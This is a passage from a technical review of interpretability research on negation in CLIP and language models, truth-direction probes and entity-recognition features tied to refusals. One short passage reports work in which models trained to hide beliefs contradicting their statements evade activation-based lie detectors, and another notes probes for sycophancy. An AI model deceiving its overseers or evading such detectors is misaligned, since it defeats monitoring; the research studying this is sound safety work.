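To trace the effect of "no", they ran the text encoder on the caption without "no" and inserted single activations from the negated caption. Up to layer 3, only activations at the position of "no" made much difference. At layer 4, the effect moved to the last two positions, and from layer 8 on it was concentrated at the last position, which supplies the caption's vector. Only 8% of attention heads paid noticeable extra attention to "no", and the most selective one was in layer 4.

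These heads behaved the same way whether CLIP chose the right caption or the wrong one, so their attention doesn't explain the errors. The size of the object in the picture mattered more, with accuracy rising to 85% when the object filled at least a tenth of the image. Some apparent failures with negation may therefore be failures to detect a small object. Quantmeyer and colleagues also caution that their tracing method works only where CLIP responds correctly to "no", which limits what it can show about failures.

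Sammani and colleagues found that a linear probe could tell captions from their negated versions with at least 99% accuracy at layer 4. This shows that the activations contain information about a negating word, but not that CLIP connects it to the right object. The final vectors can still be very close together, because cosine similarity reflects everything the two captions have in common, while a probe needs only a small consistent difference to separate them.

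The group then tried to strengthen this information by moving the activation at the last text position towards the probe's direction at every layer. This raised the share of first results that met both conditions from 44.9% to 54.3% on 900 short queries. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on millions of negated captions scored 53.1%. With two smaller judge models, the fine-tuned version scored slightly higher, so the two methods perform about equally well on this test.

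The direction is the same for every query, so it can't specify what to exclude. If the group had added it only to the final vector, it would have favoured the same images for "no people" as for "no dogs". Any useful effect must come from the layers before the final vector, where the direction may change how the encoder combines "no" with the rest of the caption.

### Is one vector enough?

Some researchers argue that CLIP's design makes correct negation impossible. Brody's proof in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (2023) uses a strict standard, under which every image without a dog must have a similarity of exactly −1 to "a dog". The only vector of length 1 that meets this standard is the exact opposite of the vector for "a dog". Images of a bridge and a pizza would therefore need the same vector, so CLIP couldn't tell them apart.

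Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, set out a different list of conditions. One is that "no dog" must be less similar to "a dog" than to any other text. Together with their other conditions, this forces the vector for "no dog" to be the exact opposite of the vector for "a dog". They also require "no dog" and "no cat" to be more similar to each other than "a dog" and "a cat" are, because both denials are true of most pictures. But reversing two vectors leaves their similarity unchanged:

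(−dog) · (−cat) = dog · cat

The conditions therefore contradict each other. The proof is correct about those conditions, but image search doesn't need the last one, which compares two captions, because a search engine compares captions with images. The reversed vector in the beach example breaks that condition and still ranks the empty beach first.

If "no dog" is represented by a single vector, made by reversing the vector for "dog", the highest scores go to the images least like a dog. A picture of a cat would then score below a picture of a bridge, although neither contains a dog. *SpaceVLM* (2025) instead treats negation as a region of the embedding space. Images of dogs form a fairly compact cluster, so a similarity threshold can separate them from everything else, and "no dog" can mean anywhere outside the cluster.

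### Repairs and their limits

Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on captions that mention absent objects and on multiple-choice questions with negated options. They also included an important control with ordinary captions.

| Further training | Retrieval, ordinary captions | Retrieval, negated captions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Ordinary captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
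| Negated captions | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Negated captions and multiple choice | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Training on negated captions improved negated retrieval by 9.8 percentage points, but training on ordinary captions alone accounted for 6.5 of those points. The benefit of negated captions is much clearer in the multiple-choice scores, which fell when the model was trained on ordinary captions. Adding multiple-choice training raised those scores further but reduced retrieval accuracy somewhat.

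Kang and colleagues compare every word of the caption with every patch of the image, rather than using a single vector for the caption, and pass the resulting grid of similarities to a small network. Their method scored 48.6% on the same multiple-choice task, up from 41.5% for the version of CLIP it was built on. When they trained it on artificial scenes instead of photographs, it scored 38.8%, worse than CLIP. The fine-tuned CLIP in the table reached 54.4% with a single vector per caption, so the geometric limit doesn't explain why ordinary CLIP scores only 39%.

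Other repairs change different parts of the system. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) fine-tunes only the front layers of the text encoder, which fits Quantmeyer and colleagues' finding that CLIP processes "no" early. It uses separate training objectives for denying something that is in the image and denying something that isn't. *Not Just What's There* adds a negation module and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged to preserve the model's existing abilities. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) replaces caption matching with multiple-choice training, on the grounds that scarce data is only part of the problem.

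Fine-tuning may not carry over to unusual scenes. Sammani and colleagues generated images for ten queries, such as "a giraffe but not outdoors" and "a book not made of paper". The original CLIP put a correct image first for six of the queries, two fine-tuned versions each did so for five, and the method that shifts activations did so for eight. With so few queries, the ranking could easily change in a larger test.

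Models that process the image and the question together and then write an answer don't have to compress each into one vector, but they also struggle with negation. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) gave 20 such models 7,379 two-choice questions. The models did substantially worse on negated questions than on the originals. As models got larger, performance on negated questions fell and then rose. In Yoon and colleagues' newer test, Claude Sonnet 5 still gave the same answer after the question was negated for 26% of the questions in one image collection and 31% in the other.

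## Negated statements and the directions that track truth

"Paris is not in Italy" is a true negated statement. To judge it, a language model has to represent that Paris and Italy don't go together, register the "not" and combine the two. Many researchers have looked for the result in a signed code for truth, a single direction in activation space with true statements at one end and false ones at the other. Negated statements are a good test of such a code because they can be true when the things they mention don't go together.

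### Probes that fail on "not"

In early work on truth probes, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for the 60-layer LLaMA 30b. They trained the probes on affirmative statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested them on a topic left out of training and on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negations were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

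| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts, with other negations in training | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated companies, with other negations in training | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

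If "not" simply reversed the probes' predictions, they would score about 18% on the negated facts. Their actual scores were between 18% and chance, so the predictions were only partly reversed.

Accuracy stayed low even when the training data included negations from the other topic and the affirmative versions of the test statements. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned something that correlates with truth in the training data, not truth itself. But for the test on facts, only 550 of about 16,600 training statements were negated, so a probe could get all of them wrong and still do well in training.

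### Truth or close association

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) fed simple statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", to three sizes of LLaMA-2 and recorded the activations at the full stop. One of their methods defines the truth direction as the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities depended on whether the statements contained "not". The directions for affirmative and negated statements were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and aligned in later layers.

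Marks and Tegmark's explanation is that the model may represent both truth and "close association". Beijing and China are closely associated, so "Beijing is in China" has both properties, while "Beijing is not in China" has the association but is false. If association has the larger effect on the activations, a direction learned from affirmative statements will classify false negated statements as true and true ones as false.

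The same reversal can happen without the word "not". In the 13B model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y", whereas in the 70B model both forms shared one direction.

A probe could also detect how probable the text is instead of whether it is true. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, much like the models that repeat an excluded answer. Truth correlated with log probability at 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and at −0.63 for negated ones. To check whether probability explains the truth direction, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings. These probes did worse than chance on some sets of statements where true sentences tend to be improbable, so probability doesn't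 fully explain the truth direction.

They also shifted activations along the truth direction while the model judged Spanish translations, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means that the model labels a false statement true as confidently as it labels a true one, or the reverse. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction learned from affirmative city statements scored 0.77 for turning false into true and 0.90 for turning true into false. Adding negated city statements to the training data raised these scores to 0.85 and 0.97.

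This shows that the model uses the direction, but not that the direction represents truth. All the translations were affirmative, so making two words seem closely associated would have the same effect as making the statement seem true. Even the direction derived from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54.

### Two directions instead of one

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that truth occupies two dimensions:

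activation = mean + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G separates true from false statements in the same way whether they are affirmative or negated. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P also separates them, but the separation reverses when the statements are negated.

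Suppose t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). Measured from the mean, true affirmative statements then lie at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), so a probe trained only on affirmative statements points along (1, 2).

| Statement | τ | p | Activation minus mean | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
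| Paris is not in Italy | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe along (1, 2) gives the true negated statement −3 and the false one +3, so it gets both backwards.

The product τ·p is +1 for both sentences about Paris and France and −1 for both about Paris and Italy. So t_P tracks whether the city is in the country, regardless of "not", as a direction for "close association" would. It doesn't mark the presence of "not", unlike the direction that adds or removes negation in translations.

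The formula also accounts for the three arrangements in LLaMA-2-13B. Affirmative statements separate along t_G + t_P and negated ones along t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular and have lengths g and q, the cosine similarity of the two truth directions is

(g² − q²) / (g² + q²)

In the example, this is −0.6. The directions are exact opposites if g is zero, perpendicular if g and q are equal, and identical if q is zero.

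### Training on both kinds of statement

If half the training statements are negated, the contributions of t_P cancel. The average true statement is then at (1, 0) and the average false one at (−1, 0). A probe along the line between them classifies all four statements correctly (last column of the table).

A few negated statements aren't enough. If a share s of both the true and the false statements is negated, the difference between the averages points along (1, 2 − 4s). A true negated statement then scores

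1 − 2(2 − 4s) = 8s − 3

which is positive only if s is above 3/8. With 3% negated statements, roughly the share in Levinstein and Herrmann's test on facts, the score is −2.76. This may partly explain why their extra training data helped so little, although their neural-network probes could fit more complicated patterns than a difference between averages.

Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier on simple affirmative and negated statements. It was about 94% accurate both on simple statements and on 52 more realistic scenarios in which a language model generates lies. They couldn't test every kind of text, so they acknowledge in *Truth is Universal* that t_G, the general truth direction, might be a combination of other features.

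*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses the same logic to find the two directions, adding the affirmative and negated truth directions to get t_G and subtracting them to get t_P. In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper also compares a single truth axis, found without training a probe, with a full linear probe. It scores both by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The axis reached 0.938 and the probe 0.989, so the axis misses some of the available information.

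Training probes on statements and their opposites doesn't always give a direction that the model relies on more. When Marks and Tegmark added "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones, the probes became more accurate on Spanish translations. But the direction's effect when used to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements as true fell from 0.71 to 0.26. They call this surprising and don't explain it.

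### From the fact to the verdict

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, argue that the two-dimensional picture describes only a passing stage in the model's processing. They trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative city statements separated the true ones from the false ones almost perfectly. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. They began to rank negated statements correctly in the middle layers.

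The two directions changed in the same order. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. After that, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share shrank. In the formula, variation grows with the square of a direction's length, so at layer 7 t_P would be about twice as long as t_G, as in the example.

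Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes mainly capture surface features such as sentence polarity. But every statement in the negated set contains "not", so a probe that detected only this word would score 0.5, not 0. To rank the statements backwards, the probe needs activations that already reflect whether the city is in the country. The early layers have probably retrieved the fact but haven't yet combined it with "not". The timing roughly matches what Zhou and colleagues found in the base version of this model, where attention around layer 14 brings information about a denial to the last token.

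### Bigger models and further training

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the failures under negation to the language model, not to the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the 70B model trained to follow instructions.

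Success here means only an AUROC above 0.5. Bao and colleagues also chose one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found t_P and t_G about equally strong, so some of the failures might disappear a few layers later. But depth doesn't easily explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because their probes used the last few layers of an older model. Those results fit Bao and colleagues' explanation better.

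Further training can reverse the direction within the same model. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows two open models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus, from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The paper trains a probe on simple statements and applies it to negated ones. The table shows the gap between the probe's average scores for true and false negated statements, in standard deviations. A negative number means the probe scored the false ones higher on average.

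| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.28 | +0.69 |
| Apertus | −1.43 | +3.05 |

Before fine-tuning, both models answered "False" almost every time. Yet probes trained on negated statements separated true from false almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning. The models therefore already encoded which negated statements were true, but not along the direction that worked for simple statements. The paper doesn't test whether the wrong answers on individual statements followed that direction.

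### Longer texts, harder statements and lies

A truth direction can also depend on the surrounding text. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the direction without the question. The final token also changed from a full stop to a colon, but a control with a full stop in both cases gave consistent results.

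*How Context Shapes Truth*, by Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, compared truth directions with and without added context in four models. The two directions were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in the middle ones. Context generally moved true and false statements further apart, which should make them easier to separate. But a probe still needs the right direction, and Bürger and colleagues list longer contexts among the problems their method has yet to solve.

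*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tests whether a probe's verdicts stay coherent when affirmed or negated premises precede a statement. As Poulis and colleagues describe the results, adding a premise can also shift the verdict.

Statements that require counting are harder for probes than statements with a single "not". Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sentences that count how many of two cities are in a country. Its AUROC on lists of five cities was 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. The activations therefore contained information about whether the longer statements were true, but along a different direction.

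A general truth direction can exist even when probes fail to transfer between kinds of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on factual truth fail to detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and vice versa. Training on all the kinds of truth together still produces a direction that works across them, much as training on both affirmative and negated sentences recovers t_G.

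But success on scripted lies may not carry over to hidden beliefs. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models and found that they worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold beliefs that contradict what they say, and every detector based on activations did much worse on these models.

Most of these experiments negate a statement by adding "not" or "doesn't", so they don't show whether the same two directions also work for "never", negative prefixes, as in "unwilling", or two negations in one sentence.

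### Statements with no verdict

The formula has no value of τ for a statement such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Both places are invented, so a model has no facts to support the statement or its negation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, call such statements "neither" and argue that a probe needs a third answer for them.

A two-way probe outputs the probability that a statement is true, and the remainder is the probability that it is false, so the probe can't give both a low probability. An output of 50% could mean "no verdict", but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that it could also mean the probe can't read the activation.

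A probe's output for a statement about an invented city is often not near 50%. Suppose true statements are at (3, 0), false ones at (−3, 0) and statements about invented cities at (0, 4). If the probe is trained only on the true and false statements, the training data don't determine k in its weights (1, k), because those statements have a second coordinate of zero and any k classifies them perfectly. But a statement about an invented city scores 4k, so the probe gives it an 88% probability of being true if k is 0.5 and 12% if k is −0.5.

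Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method has four parts:

1. It looks at every token instead of only the last one, because the truth of "The city of Riga is in Latvia" depends on what comes after "in".
2. It trains one probe to separate true statements from all others, a second for false statements and a third for "neither".
3. Softmax combines their scores into three probabilities.
4. A calibration step, called conformal prediction, returns a set of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. The set can hold several labels or none.

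They tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word definitions. The city statements, about half of them negated, consisted of 2,768 true, 2,732 false and 1,752 "neither". To let two-way probes abstain, they added the calibration step and counted a statement as "neither" unless exactly one label remained. These probes still often confidently labelled statements about invented things as true or false. The three-way method was more accurate and transferred better to other topics. When asked directly, the models tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often.

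### Is "false" the opposite of "true"?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that truth and falsehood aren't opposite ends of a single direction, because the directions of their "true" and "false" probes weren't exact opposites. They measured this with effective rank, which is 1 for two directions on the same line and 2 for perpendicular directions of equal length. The average was 1.93.

But these directions can differ even if the model uses a signed code for truth. Suppose the first number is +1 for true and −1 for false, and the second is +1 if the model recognises the names and −1 if it doesn't:

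| Statements | Activation | Average minus average of the other two groups |
|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| False | (−1, 1) | (−1.5, 1) |
| Invented names | (0, −1) | (0, −2) |

The "true" and "false" directions in the last column have a cosine similarity of −0.38 and, by the usual definition, an effective rank of 1.96. Truth itself lies on a single axis, but the two directions aren't opposites because each also has to exclude the invented names. The measured value of 1.93 is therefore compatible with a signed code plus a separate signal for unfamiliar names.

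Measuring where the "neither" statements fall on the line from false to true would be more informative. If they fall near the middle, the model appears to represent truth with a signed code. If they fall at the false end, the model may treat statements as false unless something supports them.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the models use the "true" direction. They shifted the activation just before the final words of a statement such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia" and compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random one. The standardised difference was 0.439 for their direction, 0.411 for Bürger and colleagues' method and 0.155 for a plain difference between averages. They didn't run this test on the "neither" direction, so it may be one that a monitor can read but the model doesn't use.

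The "neither" probe may also be detecting unfamiliar names rather than the lack of a truth value. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* compares statements about invented things with claims from well-known fiction, treating both as neither true nor false. Statements about invented things moved a probe's boundary between true and false more than the fictional claims did, and the fictional claims clustered together more consistently. The paper attributes the difference mainly to how familiar the model is with the subject, not to the form of the sentence.

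## How models tell a known name from an unknown one

The probe for "neither" statements may have been responding to unfamiliar names, and language models do carry a signal for whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for features that separate names a model has facts about from names it doesn't. They studied Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

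### Finding the two features

The group took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had each base model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between.

They then ran a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at the last token of each name and gave every feature a score:

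score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature active on 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7. To find features for unknown names, the group reversed the subtraction. Because a feature might work for players but not for songs, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types. They also dropped any feature active on more than 2% of tokens in random text. The best features were in the middle layers.

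In Gemma 2 2B, the top feature for known names is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The top feature for unknown names is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". In the group's examples, the features also respond to other names, such as those of companies, monuments and places in fantasy worlds.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The table shows how many titles activated each feature.

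| Feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| For unknown names | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| For known names | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The known-name and unknown-name features respond in the right direction, but in Gemma 2 2B at least 41% of the songs activated neither. An inactive unknown-name feature is therefore poor evidence that the model knows a name. These songs don't show whether the model has two separate features or one axis of familiarity, because an SAE would also leave a gap in the middle of a single axis, as in the earlier window example.

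The unknown-name feature might simply respond to improbable strings of letters. Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between either the known-name or the unknown-name feature and the probability of the current token in ordinary text. This is weak evidence because both features are inactive on more than 99% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B, which alone keeps the correlation low. A better test would compare known and unknown names with equally predictable spelling.

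### Making a chat model decline or invent

The sparse autoencoders and the labels came from the base models. Google trained the chat versions further, partly on examples of declining to answer. To see whether the same features matter in the chat models, the group asked them 100 questions about unknown names. They scaled a feature's direction to about twice the length of the residual stream vector, then added it to the residual stream at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message.

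Adding the unknown-name direction made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, and could make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction made the model decline slightly less often. The model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer with the known-name direction added. The researchers also altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, and the model then declined far less often. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama, and in Llama adding the known-name direction didn't reduce refusals.

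*Dr. No* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in vision-language models, where strengthening features associated with abstention helped more than weakening features associated with committing to an answer.

Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training reuses a recognition mechanism that the base model already had. One reason for caution is that the model's answers changed with the strength of the intervention. When they asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unaltered chat model answered "Berlin, Germany". With the intervention at a strength of 200, the model answered that it had no access to such information. At 500, which is within the range used for the main test, it began describing him as a professional soccer player.

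### Less attention to unfamiliar names

The unknown-name direction also affects how the model looks up facts. Ferrando and colleagues found the same two steps in Gemma that earlier work had found in other models:

1. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token.
2. Later heads, working at the end of the prompt, attend to that token and copy facts from it. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head in layer 18 promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and one in layer 20 promotes "NBA".

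These later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction to a known name reduced their attention to it, while adding the known-name direction to an unknown name increased it. The unknown-name feature may therefore stop the model from retrieving facts it has, as well as marking a gap.

The evidence is stronger for the known-name feature than for the unknown-name feature. In Gemma 2 9B, the known-name feature raised attention more than each of ten random features did. The top unknown-name feature lowered attention clearly more than only one of the ten random features, although the second-best unknown-name feature lowered it clearly more than nine of them.

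### The features at their ordinary strength

If the chat model relies on these features, changing them within their normal range should change its answers. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the same two features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They first confirmed that adding the unknown-name direction works, then set the feature to chosen values at the last token of the name. The first row of the table comes from a different set of 400 questions than the other two rows.

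| Change to the unknown-name feature | Change in share of questions declined |
|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues' method, from the name to the end of the prompt | +46.0 points |
| The high value that this method produces, at the name only | +12.0 points |
| A high but natural value, at the name only | +1.5 points |

The last change is too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the original effect seems to require both an unnaturally strong signal and changes at later tokens.

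Che and Li also paired questions about unknown names with questions of the same kind about known names. Gemma declined to answer the questions about unknown names 27.7 percentage points more often. Che and Li copied a feature's value from one question to the other and measured how much of this gap the copy reproduced or removed. For comparison, they did the same with the average difference between all activations for unknown and known names, a direction that doesn't depend on an SAE.

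| What they copied | Gap reproduced in known names | Gap removed in unknown names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's unknown-name feature | 12% | 7% |
| Gemma's known-name feature | 5% | 20% |
| Gemma's average difference | 27% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B's average difference | 89% | 7% |

None of the four single-feature effects was clearly above zero. Gemma's average difference had a much larger effect, so the model seems to use information about familiarity at the name, but one SAE feature captures little of it. Llama shows the opposite pattern to Gemma. Its direction is almost enough to make the model decline, but removing it has little effect, perhaps because other tokens or layers carry the same information.

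The known-name feature didn't explain factual recall either. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole residual stream from the common name to the alias recovered almost all of that difference, but copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

These results weaken the claim that chat training reuses the particular features Ferrando and colleagues found. They don't rule out a small role, because an edit at one token can miss a computation spread across several tokens. In a separate test on refusals, Che and Li found that removing a direction at one token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it at every token and layer lowered them by 45.

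### A default that a famous name switches off

Lindsey and colleagues found a different arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model made by Anthropic. When they gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without a conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball". Michael Batkin is an unknown name, and a plausible sport is a reasonable continuation. When they asked the same thing as a user's question, the model's reply was an apology for having no record of such a sports figure.

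They used attribution graphs, with the limits described earlier, to trace how the model arrives at the apology:

1. The question activates features about sport, which promote the name of a sport.
2. Features that respond to conversations in general activate a group of "can't answer" features.
3. The tokens of "Michael Batkin", together with a general feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features. These further strengthen the "can't answer" features.
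4. Nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, so the apology wins over naming a sport.

For Michael Jordan, the second step would lead to the same apology, but features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The model then answers "Basketball".

The group tested this account by changing features while the model ran.

| Question about | Change | Result |
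|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Strengthen "known entity" and "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, including chess |
| Michael Jordan | Weaken "known answer" features | Sometimes replies with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan | Activate "unknown name" features | Doesn't decline |

The third result surprised the researchers. They also had to change the features by large amounts compared with the features' usual activations, and they concluded that their circuit is only part of the explanation.

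The evidence that the "can't answer" group is active by default is indirect. Lindsey and colleagues inferred it because the features that feed the group are active in conversations of all kinds. They don't report measuring the group itself on neutral messages, such as a greeting, which would show more directly whether it stays active until something suppresses it. The default is also limited to conversations, since the model guessed a sport when given the same words without the chat format.

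### A familiar name with a missing fact

In this circuit, recognising a name can suppress the "can't answer" features even if the model lacks the fact needed to answer. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of their own team, the model replied that it couldn't name one with confidence.

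An invented example shows how this can happen. Let k be the strength of recognition. The "unknown name" feature computes u = ReLU(3 − k), and the "can't answer" feature computes c = ReLU(2 + u − k), where the 2 comes from the chat format. The model declines to answer if c is above 2.

| Question | k | u | c | Model has the fact | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | 0 | 3 | 5 | No | Declines |
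| Michael Jordan's sport | 4 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Answers correctly |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | 2 | 1 | 1 | No | Invents an answer |

Neither formula uses the column for whether the model has the fact. Once c is low, the features that promote an answer produce the most plausible one available, and a famous deep learning paper is a plausible guess for a deep learning researcher.

The real activations fit this pattern. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers strongly suppressed them, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and the model eventually declined to answer. Strengthening the same features for Batson made the model invent a paper. So "known answer" is a misleading label for at least some of these features, because they can be active when the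 model doesn't know the answer.

This is one example, and a model might also fail to recall a Karpathy paper that it has learned. But Ferrando and colleagues' definition of a known name allows the same error. A film counts as known if the model gets two facts right, such as its genre and release date, even if the model can't name the screenwriter. A feature selected with these labels can't be expected to show which fact is missing.

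For that reason, the group also searched for features that separate right answers from wrong ones, excluding questions the model declined. In the older chat model Gemma 2B, they found one that does this with an AUROC of 0.73 at the end of the user's message. In ordinary text, this feature is active on sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation", so it seems to respond to the idea of something being unknown or undisclosed, much as the GPT-2 feature for "absent" responds to mentions of absence.

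### Saying "I don't know" when the answer is available

A model can also make the opposite error and decline a question that it could answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be a preschool student, was asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know and offered to play with blocks. Without the instruction, or when told to be a graduate student, it answered 3√3.

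The attribution graph shows features for children speaking and for role-playing as a child, which strengthen an "I don't know" response. A feature for problems that can't easily be solved also strengthens it. This feature is active for the graduate student too, who answers anyway, so it isn't enough by itself. The feature is inactive for the square root of 25, which the "preschooler" answers, and activating it there makes the model more likely to say it doesn't know.

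Anthropic presents this as a preliminary result from a single graph. Still, it suggests that something other than missing knowledge can activate an "I don't know" feature, so an active feature doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the knowledge.

### Rival accounts or two stages

The Gemma features and the Claude circuit seem to encode missing knowledge differently. Gemma's unknown-name feature is active on only about 0.5% of tokens in ordinary text, so it isn't on by default. It resembles the ReLU(c − p) neuron from the example of a room without a window, with c standing for "a name ends here" and p for recognition. Claude's "can't answer" features are closer to being on by default, at least within conversations, since they activate even without a name.

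However, Claude has both kinds of feature. Its "unknown name" features activate when the model doesn't recognise a name, as Gemma's feature does, and they strengthen the "can't answer" features. The simplest reading is that the two studies describe different stages of one process, in which the model first detects whether it recognises a name and later combines this with the setting to determine whether to decline.

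This reading also explains why activating "unknown name" features didn't make Claude decline the Jordan question, although a similar change worked in Gemma. In the invented example, raising u from 0 to 3 for Jordan gives c = ReLU(2 + 3 − 4) = 1, and the model still answers because recognition also suppresses "can't answer" directly. Raising u to 10 gives c = 8, and the model declines. Ferrando and colleagues used very strong changes, which may have overwhelmed this direct suppression.

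The order of training is also consistent with this account. Gemma's recognition features already exist in the base model, whose training does little to encourage declining to answer. Chat training could then add a default of declining and connect the recognition features to it.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, argue for a sharper separation between detecting an invented name and declining to answer. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a linear probe perfectly distinguished questions about real and invented things from layer 5 onwards. But the average difference between the two groups' activations was almost perpendicular to a direction that promotes refusal words, with a cosine similarity of −0.06. Strengthening an SAE feature that was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones didn't make the model decline more often, even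 at 50 times the feature's usual strength.

They conclude that detecting an invented name and declining to answer are separate computations. The perpendicular directions don't establish this, because a neuron can read one direction and write to another. A two-stage circuit like Claude's could therefore have perpendicular directions for "unknown name" and "can't answer" even though the first drives the second. The failed intervention is better evidence, but the feature it targeted is in layer 22, after the heads in layers 18 and 20 that fetch facts about a name. Intervening on a feature in an earlier layer might have more effect.

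### Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Polish names

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested recognition in twelve chat models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3. The dataset contained 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities and 240 invented ones. Brzezinka used linear probes, rather than SAE features, on the last token of questions such as "Who is …?".

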